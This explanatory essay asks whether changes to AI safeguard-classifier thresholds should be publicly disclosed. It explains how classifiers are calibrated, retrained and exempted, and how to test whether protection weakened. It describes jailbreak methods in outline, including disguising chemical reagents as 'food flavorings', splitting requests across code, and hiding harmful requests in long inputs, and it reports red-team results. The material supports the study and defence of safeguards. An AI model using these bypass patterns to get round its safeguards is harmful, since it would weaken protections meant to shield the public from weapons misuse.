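# Should changes to deployed AI safeguard thresholds be publicly disclosed and justified?

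## What a safeguard threshold is and what can change after launch

AI companies use smaller automated systems, called safeguard classifiers, to catch dangerous requests to their large models, and they keep adjusting these classifiers after a model launches. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic announced an adjustment that would make Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, hand biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often. Should a company have to publicly disclose and justify such a change?

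The answer depends partly on what the company changed, and "changing the threshold" can mean several things.

### From a request to a score to an action

A safeguard classifier reads a request, an answer or both, and returns a score that estimates how likely the text is to be dangerous. The company sets a decision threshold, and the system acts on any text that scores above it, so lowering the threshold blocks more text.

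*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early version of the design that Anthropic uses. One classifier reads the user's prompt. After each token (a word or part of one) that the model writes, a second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer there. It cannot reverse that decision, so a single score wrongly above the threshold ends a long harmless answer.

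The classifier's training starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to permit and what to restrict. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted but purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model uses the rules to generate large numbers of sample requests and answers for training the classifier.

Newer systems have more than one threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute because it reads internal activations the main model already produces while answering. If the probe's score is high, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier and then decides on a weighted sum, 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. In a month-long trial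 on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Raising the probe's threshold would save compute, but the larger, better classifier would then check fewer exchanges. A higher final threshold would let through more exchanges that both classifiers had already checked.

### Two kinds of error

A true positive is a dangerous request that the classifier blocks, and a true negative is a harmless request that it lets through. The two kinds of error are false positives, which are harmless requests that it blocks, and false negatives, which are dangerous requests that it lets through. The invented counts below show one classifier at three thresholds, applied to 100,000 requests of which 100 are dangerous.

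| Decision threshold | Dangerous, blocked (true positives) | Dangerous, let through (false negatives) | Harmless, blocked (false positives) | Harmless, let through (true negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 200 | 99,700 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 98,900 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 6,000 | 93,900 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 20 more dangerous requests and blocks 800 more harmless ones, or 40 for each extra catch. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches 8 more dangerous requests and blocks 5,000 more harmless ones, or 625 for each extra catch. Changing the threshold can't reduce both missed dangerous requests and blocked harmless ones. Because dangerous requests are rare, most blocked requests are harmless even at the most permissive setting (200 out of 270).

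A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests without letting more dangerous ones through. If the company retrains its classifier and the new version blocks the same 90 dangerous requests but only 150 harmless ones, total blocks fall from 1,090 to 240, a drop of 78%. If the company instead keeps the old classifier and raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, total blocks fall to 270, a drop of 75%, but 20 more dangerous requests get through. Users would see nearly the same improvement in both cases.

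The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the August change a "loosening". The word is therefore accurate about the number of blocks, but it doesn't show whether danger increased. Anthropic attributed the change to a retrained classifier. It said it had verified that the new one would "still generally trigger" on research biology that is harmful or dual-use (able to serve good or harmful ends), but it gave no threshold.

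Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), explained that it sets its classifiers to fire on requests it knows are probably benign, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It does this partly because it is unsure whether borderline requests are harmful. The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick the safeguards, because a weak jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was probably harmless anyway. A company that shrinks the margin therefore blocks fewer legitimate requests but may also lose some protection against jailbreaks. How much it loses depends on whether the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

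### Five things a company can change

Recalibration here means any change after launch to what a safeguard catches. The threshold is the simplest thing to adjust because it is a single number and changing it requires no new training.

A company can also replace the trained classifier. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, Anthropic reported, and it also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. A score of 0.5 from a new classifier may not mean the same as 0.5 from the old one, so a company could truthfully say that its threshold hadn't changed even if the requests it blocked had changed a lot.

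The classifier is trained on data produced from a set of written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For the August biology change, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to specify in detail which benign uses are allowed, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on it. The rules define what the company counts as dangerous, and outsiders can challenge them much more easily than they can challenge a score.

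A company can also change which requests its safeguards cover. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). For earlier models, the biology blocks had covered only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. Coverage can shrink too. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version let users search for software vulnerabilities, though still not develop exploits for them. The company reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, which it attributed partly to this change. Some of the reduction therefore came from a decision to allow requests that the old safeguards had blocked as intended, rather than from a more accurate classifier, and readers couldn't tell this from the 60% figure alone.

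Finally, a company can change who is exempt. Trusted access programmes give vetted users less restrictive safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, for example, was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted for such users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a later model that vetted organisations can access through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services. Admitting a thousand more people to such a programme would not change any classifier, and ordinary users would notice nothing, but more people could get answers to dangerous questions.

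One announcement can combine several of these changes. The August change involved new rules and a new classifier, so a single figure for the fall in fallbacks does not separate their effects.

### What the system does when a classifier fires

The same score can lead to different treatment. The system can openly refuse the request, or it can visibly reroute it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Fable 5 launched with Claude Opus 4.8 as its fallback, and by August biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. Such a switch changes how much help a user can get with a flagged request, even if the classifier and its threshold stay the same.

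Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes other measures, some milder and some harsher, including adding instructions to the model's prompt to steer a reply away from harm, warning users, and closing their accounts. A classifier can also score live traffic and log the results without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues ran the trial mentioned above this way, as a "shadow deployment".

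The most disputed response is silent degradation, where the model answers but is deliberately made less helpful. Anthropic described such a measure in its system card for Fable 5, the report on tests and safeguards published with the model. The measure covered requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026) lists the methods: rewriting the prompt, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, and making small add-on adjustments to its trained parameters. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

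Although the share was small, the measure drew objections from both researchers who usually criticise Anthropic and safety experts who usually side with it, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the measure "appalling". Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic said it would make these safeguards visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff".

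Users can notice a refusal or an announced fallback and complain about it, but outsiders depend almost entirely on the company to learn of logging or silent degradation, because neither is visible to users.

### The other meaning of "threshold"

Companies also use "threshold" to mean a level of dangerous capability. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that models of that class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". This is a capability threshold, the point at which a company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Deciding that a model has reached it is a judgement about the model and does not directly determine any classifier setting.

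A company can move a decision threshold without changing its safety framework, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found the new model more capable in biology than its predecessor but still short of the next risk tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that ties its safeguards to what its models can do. It therefore kept the restrictions on research biology. In the same release, it made its cybersecurity safeguards trigger less often. A company could make such changes every week, provided the remaining protection is still as strong as the framework requires.

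### Who has a stake

Users want harmless questions answered, and they want to know which model is answering. Over-blocking is a serious problem for some users. Even after the August change, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology research or drug development. For researchers who study AI, an unannounced safeguard change can also spoil an experiment that assumed a stable model.

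An exact threshold, or a precise account of what a classifier no longer catches, could also save attackers a good deal of trial and error. Competitors might use the details to copy a safeguard, or to get round one meant to stop distillation. Safeguards can also restrict competitors. According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained to his followers that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Whether or not his complaint is fair, a safeguard needs a better explanation if it also hinders rivals.

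Regulators can act abruptly on safeguards. In June 2026 the US government learned of the Amazon bypass and placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

That leaves the public, most of whom will never use the model but who would bear the harm if a dangerous request succeeded. Their position is weak because blocked customers complain quickly, while a dangerous request that the safeguard misses may leave no visible sign for months, or ever. The everyday pressure on a company is therefore mostly to block less.

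### Disclosing, justifying, documenting and reviewing

Disclosing a change means telling people outside the company that it happened and what it affects. Justifying it means giving reasons, with enough evidence for readers to judge them. Documenting it means keeping a dated record of what changed, the test results and who approved it, though the company may keep that record private. Reviewing it means having someone who did not make the change examine it, before or after it takes effect.

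A company can do any of these without the rest. It can disclose a change without justifying it, as in a release note that promises "fewer false positives," or document a change carefully in an internal file without telling anyone outside. When Anthropic replaced its cybersecurity classifier in June 2026, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested both the old and new safeguards. This was outside review, but Anthropic's announcement included only the researchers' general verdict that both were extraordinarily strong.

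The silent limits on AI research are the awkward case, because Anthropic did disclose them. In one paragraph of a 319-page system card, it described the limits and explained that it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. But the people whose answers got worse would have seen nothing in the conversation. Disclosing a change in documentation is different from notifying the people it affects, so a disclosure rule must specify which it requires. It must also specify which changes count, since companies adjust classifiers too often for every adjustment to deserve an announcement. The usual test is whether a change is material, meaning large enough to alter a reader's judgement of the risk or a user's reliance on the service.

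## How a deployed classifier is recalibrated

### Signals from live traffic

When a classifier blocks harmless requests, the mistakes show up in complaints, appeals and the flag rate (the share of traffic the classifier acts on). For users who think the flag is wrong, the GPT-5.5 blocking message shown in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) suggests rephrasing the request, or applying for vetted access if they do security work. A burst of rephrased requests can therefore be a sign of over-blocking, but attackers also rephrase requests to test what the classifier will block.

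Nobody complains when a classifier lets a dangerous request through, so the company has to search for these misses itself. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for reporting ways around the safeguards, and it used offline classifiers to help find jailbreaks that the live ones had missed. It also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked login details.

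### Finding the cause

The company then has to work out what failed, which may not be the classifier. In the bug bounty run by Sharma and colleagues, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. One report caused by this error looked like a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every dangerous question in a field, but retraining the classifier would not have fixed it.

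Sometimes a classifier's input lacks the evidence needed to detect an attack. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who told the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The answers then looked harmless to a classifier that did not also read the prompt, and a threshold low enough to catch them would presumably block many answers about cooking too. Other attackers split a forbidden question across several functions in a codebase and had the model reassemble it. The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but used 50% more computing power than the earlier pair of classifiers.

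A fix is more urgent when the attack leaves the model more useful. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but its score fell to 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found that difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance even less.

Over-blocking can be deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The classifier was applying its rules roughly as written, so the company had to change the rules to reduce the blocking.

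### Moving along a curve, or to a better one

At any given threshold, a classifier catches some share of dangerous requests and blocks some share of harmless ones. Plotting these two shares against each other for every possible threshold produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A company that changes only the threshold moves the classifier along this curve, trading one kind of error for the other.

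Retraining produces a new classifier with its own curve, ideally one that allows fewer errors of both kinds. The company still has to choose a point on the new curve, so retraining alone doesn't determine how strict the safeguard will be. Because the curve is an average over the test data, a classifier can improve overall and still get worse at, say, requests in one language.

Sharma and colleagues improved their classifier's trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing ordinary traffic. Their prototype, which put resisting attacks ahead of almost everything else, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They greatly expanded the rules describing harmless content, varied the training data more and reset the thresholds. Using the prototype's rules about dangerous weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer of a sample of the testers'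 attacks succeeded. Raising the prototype's threshold could also have cut refusals, but it could not have stopped more attacks at the same time. The comparison somewhat favors the new system because the testers had designed their attacks against the prototype.

Changing only the threshold is faster than retraining. An engineer can change the threshold in minutes, undo the change just as fast, and predict much of its effect from stored scores. Rewriting the biology rules and retraining took Anthropic several weeks. Anthropic can respond more quickly to a newly discovered jailbreak by generating synthetic attacks that resemble it and training a classifier on them. A company facing a live attack could lower the threshold at once, accept the extra false positives, and raise it again when the retrained classifier is ready. This works only if the old classifier already gives the attack a fairly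 high score.

Developers can also improve the tradeoff between false positives and missed attacks by spending more. Sharma and colleagues held false positives fixed and found that classifiers that were larger or trained on more data generally caught more attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found a cheaper method, which combines a text classifier with a linear probe that reads the main model's internal activations. The two make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than combining two text classifiers.

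### New rules and new training data

If the company decides to retrain the classifier, it starts with the written rules. The rules describing permitted content matter as much as the prohibitions, because they are how the classifier learns what not to flag.

In Sharma and colleagues' procedure, a model without safety training writes harmless and harmful requests to match the rules, then answers them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then makes more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A further model invents new attacks, some spread over several turns of conversation. The researchers also add ordinary harmless text from contractors rather than users. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to real traffic could make better classifiers, though training on customers' conversations would raise privacy questions.

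The training method also affects false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues' probe averages its scores over 16 tokens during training and uses a running average when deployed, so an isolated odd word is less likely to stop a harmless reply. Training also weights the error at each point in the text in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score at that point and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the weighting favours high scores. Training therefore penalises a confident alarm in a harmless answer heavily, but barely penalises a low score on the harmless opening of an answer that later turns dangerous. The small penalty is appropriate because nothing dangerous has appeared at that point.

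### Choosing the threshold

The company picks the threshold on held-out data, meaning examples it did not use in training. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their prompt and answer classifiers. They chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded system on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT;
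- at most 5% on single questions from WildChat;
- at most 5 points more than the unguarded system on OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much.

This method limits the burden on users by fixing the false-positive rate, and accepts whatever level of protection results. It makes classifiers easy to compare, and customers know roughly what to expect. But if attacks get better, protection falls even though the false-positive rate stays on target.

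A company can instead fix the share of dangerous requests it wants to catch and accept the false positives that follow. Cunningham and colleagues did this for the low-compute screening classifier in one of their two-stage systems, setting its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. It sent about 10% of traffic to a better classifier for a second check, a rate that would be intolerable if every flagged request were refused.

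The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of limit. On static tests, Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their text classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added more refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A classifier with a low average refusal rate can therefore still refuse chemists at a high rate.

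### Why almost every flag is false

A hypothetical service receives 100 million requests a day. One in a million is dangerous, which makes 100 dangerous requests and 99,999,900 harmless ones. The error rates below, also invented, are for one classifier at two thresholds.

| Each day | Strict setting | Permissive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous requests caught | 95% | 85% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.4% | 0.05% |
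| Dangerous requests caught | 95 | 85 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 400,000 | about 50,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.024% (1 in 4,200) | 0.17% (1 in 590) |

The last row follows from a short formula. If d is the share of requests that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous requests caught and f the share of harmless requests blocked, then

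share of flags that are correct = d·c / (d·c + (1 − d)·f).

When d is tiny, the harmless term in the denominator is much larger than the other. Even if a classifier caught all 100 dangerous requests, only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct if it also blocked 0.05% of harmless requests. For half the flags to be correct at the permissive setting, the classifier could block only 85 harmless requests a day, or about one in 1.2 million.

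Moving from the permissive to the strict setting catches 10 more dangerous requests and blocks 350,000 more harmless ones, or 35,000 for each additional dangerous one. That ratio would be absurd for a filter against swearing but might be reasonable for one against biological weapons, especially if blocked requests go to a slightly weaker model instead of going unanswered.

The arithmetic also explains why companies use two-stage systems. In the final design by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which would be 5.5 million requests on the hypothetical service. If these included nearly all the dangerous requests, about one in 55,000 would be dangerous instead of one in a million, making the larger classifier's task much easier.

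Dangerous requests aren't independent of each other, however. Ten extra misses could come from ten curious people who each learn one isolated fact, or from one determined person with a working jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model in which an attacker needs detailed help with every step of a long process and has a 60% chance of getting it each time, so the chance of completing the process falls quickly as the number of steps grows. The model doesn't hold for someone with a universal jailbreak, who can use it at every step, which is why their tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

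### Silent trial, staged release and rollback

Results on held-out data don't transfer exactly to live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on Anthropic's traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. A company can find such gaps before they affect users by running a silent trial, or shadow deployment, in which the new classifier evaluates live traffic without blocking anything. It can also run the old classifier alongside and study the requests on which the two disagree. It can't observe how attackers will adapt, because the new classifier isn't yet refusing their requests.

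In a staged release, the company then switches on the new classifier for a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This works well for catching a surge in false positives but poorly for catching new misses. On the hypothetical service, 1% of traffic would contain one dangerous request a day. Moving from the strict to the permissive setting would let through one more of these every ten days, and the company would know only if someone recognised it.

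A company can also release a model with strict safeguards and loosen them later, as Anthropic did for biology with Fable 5. Legitimate users have to put up with the false positives while the company improves the classifier.

Monitoring continues after full release, and the company should keep the old classifier ready in case it has to go back. It helps to decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, such as a confirmed universal jailbreak or a doubling of complaints, because commercial pressure makes it harder to tighten a safeguard once users are used to the looser one. A rollback also brings back the old classifier's weaknesses, including any that attackers have published. It can't recall dangerous answers given while the safeguard was too loose, whereas users who were wrongly refused while it was too strict can still get their answers late.

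### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

The published results for the first generation come from two systems, which summaries tend to conflate. Human testers attacked the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with a checklist based on an unguarded model's answers. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, the testers submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers.

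The better-known figures come from automated tests of a later, more usable system that covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% in a test of 5,681 attempts built with techniques absent from the training data. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a net increase of about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The earlier system had withstood thousands of hours of human attack but was unusable in practice, and the later one had not faced the same attack. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

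For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues had human testers attack four designs, and counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Refusals on live traffic |
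|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier (final design) | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. Anthropic reports that the final system uses about 1% as much compute as the main model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

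False positives fell, but by less than the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the earlier paper's chemical-weapons system and its small sample. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison gives the previous generation a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The final design also refused slightly more than the two designs before it, in exchange for using much less compute.

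The evidence suggests that the final design is more robust than the previous generation, but it rests on few events. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. It took them 30 hours and did not work on all eight questions. If the final design had been as breakable as the previous generation, they would have found between three and four on average, and one or none about one time in nine. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two text classifiers, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

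### Comparable work elsewhere

OpenAI also uses two stages to guard against biological misuse. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, a second classifier that needs more compute assesses it. Anthropic's probe instead screens for harmful exchanges from the start. A topic filter is easy to explain and to widen, but a request disguised as another subject might never reach the second check. Cunningham and colleagues also discuss academic work by McKenzie and colleagues (2025), who combined probes with classifiers that need more compute, and by Hua and colleagues (2025), who studied how best to combine several monitors on a fixed budget.

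### Exemptions for vetted users

Another solution to the base-rate problem is to verify who users are. A question about viruses is much less likely to be dangerous if it comes from a confirmed biologist at a reputable institute than if it comes from a stranger, so the company can relax the safeguards for the biologist and keep them strict for everyone else.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber adjusts safeguards for security work according to who the user is. In May 2026 it had three levels. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 got the standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got fewer classifier refusals for work such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking that a patch works, but OpenAI said safeguards would still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group, responsible for securing critical infrastructure, could try GPT-5.5-Cyber,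 which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable.

OpenAI illustrated the levels with a published software flaw. Standard GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit. The version for vetted users wrote one but declined to run it against a live target, which GPT-5.5-Cyber did. OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive models to adopt phishing-resistant login protection, because anyone who stole an account would also gain its exemption.

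In August 2026 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, through its vetted programme Daybreak. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports OpenAI's measurements of how often its models complete advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% when OpenAI removed the system-level cyber safeguards for vetted users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on Sol, completed 95.0%, against 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Removing the classifiers evidently had little effect on these requests, and most of the change came from training the model itself, so an outsider who looked only at classifier settings would have missed nearly all of it.

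Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Researchers apply, and Anthropic vets their organisations. Anthropic has published few details of the criteria, but for earlier exemptions from its weapons classifiers it checked by hand whether an organisation was legitimate, followed company policy and kept its information secure. OpenAI's equivalent programme permits more detailed answers on dual-use topics. OpenAI requires a service agreement and first considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use.

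Exemptions usually replace blocking with monitoring. Anthropic by default keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Until a new monitoring system is available, however, it lets eligible cybersecurity customers who already had a zero-retention agreement keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Those customers can therefore use the more permissive model without the 30-day record kept for other customers.

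## How to tell whether a change has weakened protection

Suppose a biology classifier blocks a million requests in a month, including 95 of the 100 dangerous requests that arrive. The company then retrains the classifier, and blocks fall by 85%, the figure Anthropic gave for its August change. The invented counts below show two ways this could happen.

| | Before | After, if it misses no more | After, if it misses most |
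|---|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Dangerous, blocked | 95 | 95 | 10 |
| Dangerous, let through | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Harmless, blocked | 999,905 | 149,905 | 149,990 |

Catching 85 fewer attacks changes the total number of blocks by less than 0.01%, so nobody can tell from the total whether protection weakened. A fall in total blocks would prove that the new classifier misses more attacks only if the total dropped below 95. A rise is no better evidence, because a company can block many more harmless questions without catching any more attacks.

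### Running both classifiers on the same dangerous prompts

The obvious check is to run the old and new classifiers on the same dangerous prompts. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on the weapons safeguards the company introduced that May, compares two classifiers on a set of attacks from an earlier bug bounty. The previous classifier blocked 93.1% and its replacement blocked 98.3%, so the replacement missed about a quarter as many attacks.

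The result depends heavily on which prompts go into the set. The same new classifier blocked 64.6% of WMDP (a public set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge), 72.3% of a virology test, and 100% of the material from Anthropic's own trial on planning an attack. Anthropic had not expected it to block everything in the two public sets, because their makers left out the most dangerous questions. If a later version blocked only 50% of WMDP, the drop could be a fault or intended. To tell which, the company has to decide which prompts its rules forbid before it runs the test. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide afterwards that the newly missed prompts were harmless.

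### How many prompts are enough

A classifier that misses nothing in testing may still have a miss rate above zero. If it misses a share p of dangerous prompts, the chance that it misses none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation for samples above about 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The upper limit is about 1% after 300 tests without a miss, and about 0.1% after 3,000. A single miss in 300 tests raises it to about 1.6%.

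The rule assumes that the tests are independent, and safeguard tests often aren't. Anthropic also reported that its classifier blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, but it had made all of them by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. The result is less precise than the number of attempts suggests, because they are many versions of a few questions. If the classifier had blocked every version of all 25, a cautious reader would count 25 tests and conclude only that fewer than about 11% of such questions get through.

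A tester can compare two classifiers with fewer prompts by running both on the same ones. Both classifiers catch or both miss most prompts, so a paired comparison counts only the prompts on which they disagree. Suppose the old classifier misses 5% of dangerous prompts and the new one misses 7%. With separate sets of prompts, a tester would need about 2,200 for each classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With shared prompts, about 600 are enough if the classifiers disagree on 3% of them.

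On those 600, the new classifier would typically miss 15 prompts that the old one caught, and catch 3 that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this bad for the new one would happen by chance about once in 265 tries. Experts can also read the 15 lost prompts to see what they have in common. If a company publishes only the two averages, readers can't see these disagreements. In Anthropic's comparison, the averages are consistent with anywhere from none to 1.7% of the attacks being ones that the old classifier stopped and the new one missed.

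### Results by topic, language and length

An average error score can hide a large loss of protection against one kind of request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that Google DeepMind was developing to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. One classifier missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones, which hid a harmful request in a huge amount of ordinary code. Another, which the researchers selected for further work, missed 3% of the long attacks. Yet their overall error scores were fairly close, at 3.5% and 2.6%.

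The scores were close partly because the researchers, when choosing thresholds, counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable when attacks are rare, but it means the score can improve while the classifier misses more attacks. Even the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, compared with 9% of plain ones.

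The company therefore needs a separate miss rate for each topic, language and attack type, and enough test prompts to estimate each one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, likewise applies the 3/n rule to subgroups such as age and sex. If a company spreads 3,000 prompts evenly over ten languages and finds no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.1% overall but 1% in each language. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting results by category of biological risk, alongside the false-positive rate. It also recommends a separate assessment for each major way a company offers the model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

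### Reading what the new classifier lets through

Test prompts are guesses at what attackers will ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses. The company can get some of that evidence during a silent trial by reviewing the live requests that the old classifier blocks and the new one would allow.

Reading a random sample of the newly allowed requests isn't enough to tell whether a change has weakened protection. In the worse case in the opening table, the new classifier lets through about 850,000 requests that the old one blocked, and 85 of them are dangerous, or one in 10,000. Reviewers who read 3,000 at random would have about a 74% chance of finding no dangerous ones. They would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

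Reviewers can find many more dangerous requests by reading the most suspicious ones first. Anthropic's offline classifiers, for instance, can outperform the live ones because they can take longer when no user is waiting. If such a classifier ranked all 85 dangerous requests among the top 8,500, a random sample of 3,000 from that group would contain about 30 of them. The review would still miss dangerous requests that neither the live nor the offline classifier recognises.

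### Attackers who adapt

All of these calculations use a fixed miss rate, but attackers don't choose prompts at random. They change prompts that fail and try again, then reuse any that work and may share them. A classifier with a measured miss rate of 0.1% can fail nearly every time against a person who has found wording that gets past it.

In red-teaming, people attack the system on purpose. Ordinary statistics no longer apply, because testers choose each attempt in light of the last one and stop when they like. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) adapts a betting-based method to this problem. The tester starts with a score of 1, and each result multiplies it. Suppose the system must succeed at least 90% of the time on every sizeable group of inputs, and the tester bets that it succeeds only 70% of the time on some group. A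 failure multiplies the score by 3 (0.3/0.1), and a success multiplies it by about 0.78 (0.7/0.9). If the system meets the requirement, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however the tester picks cases and whenever the tester stops. Three failures at the start bring the score to 27. In the paper's experiments on science questions and clinical notes, the method sometimes needed only about 20 observations.

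Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass certifies the whole system only if the tester's strategy would eventually find any failure that exists, and their weaker strategies often passed systems with real faults. Their guarantee also covers only failures that affect at least 5% of inputs, a threshold they chose. A jailbreak can be a string of text that no ordinary user would type, so a pass would give almost no evidence about jailbreaks.

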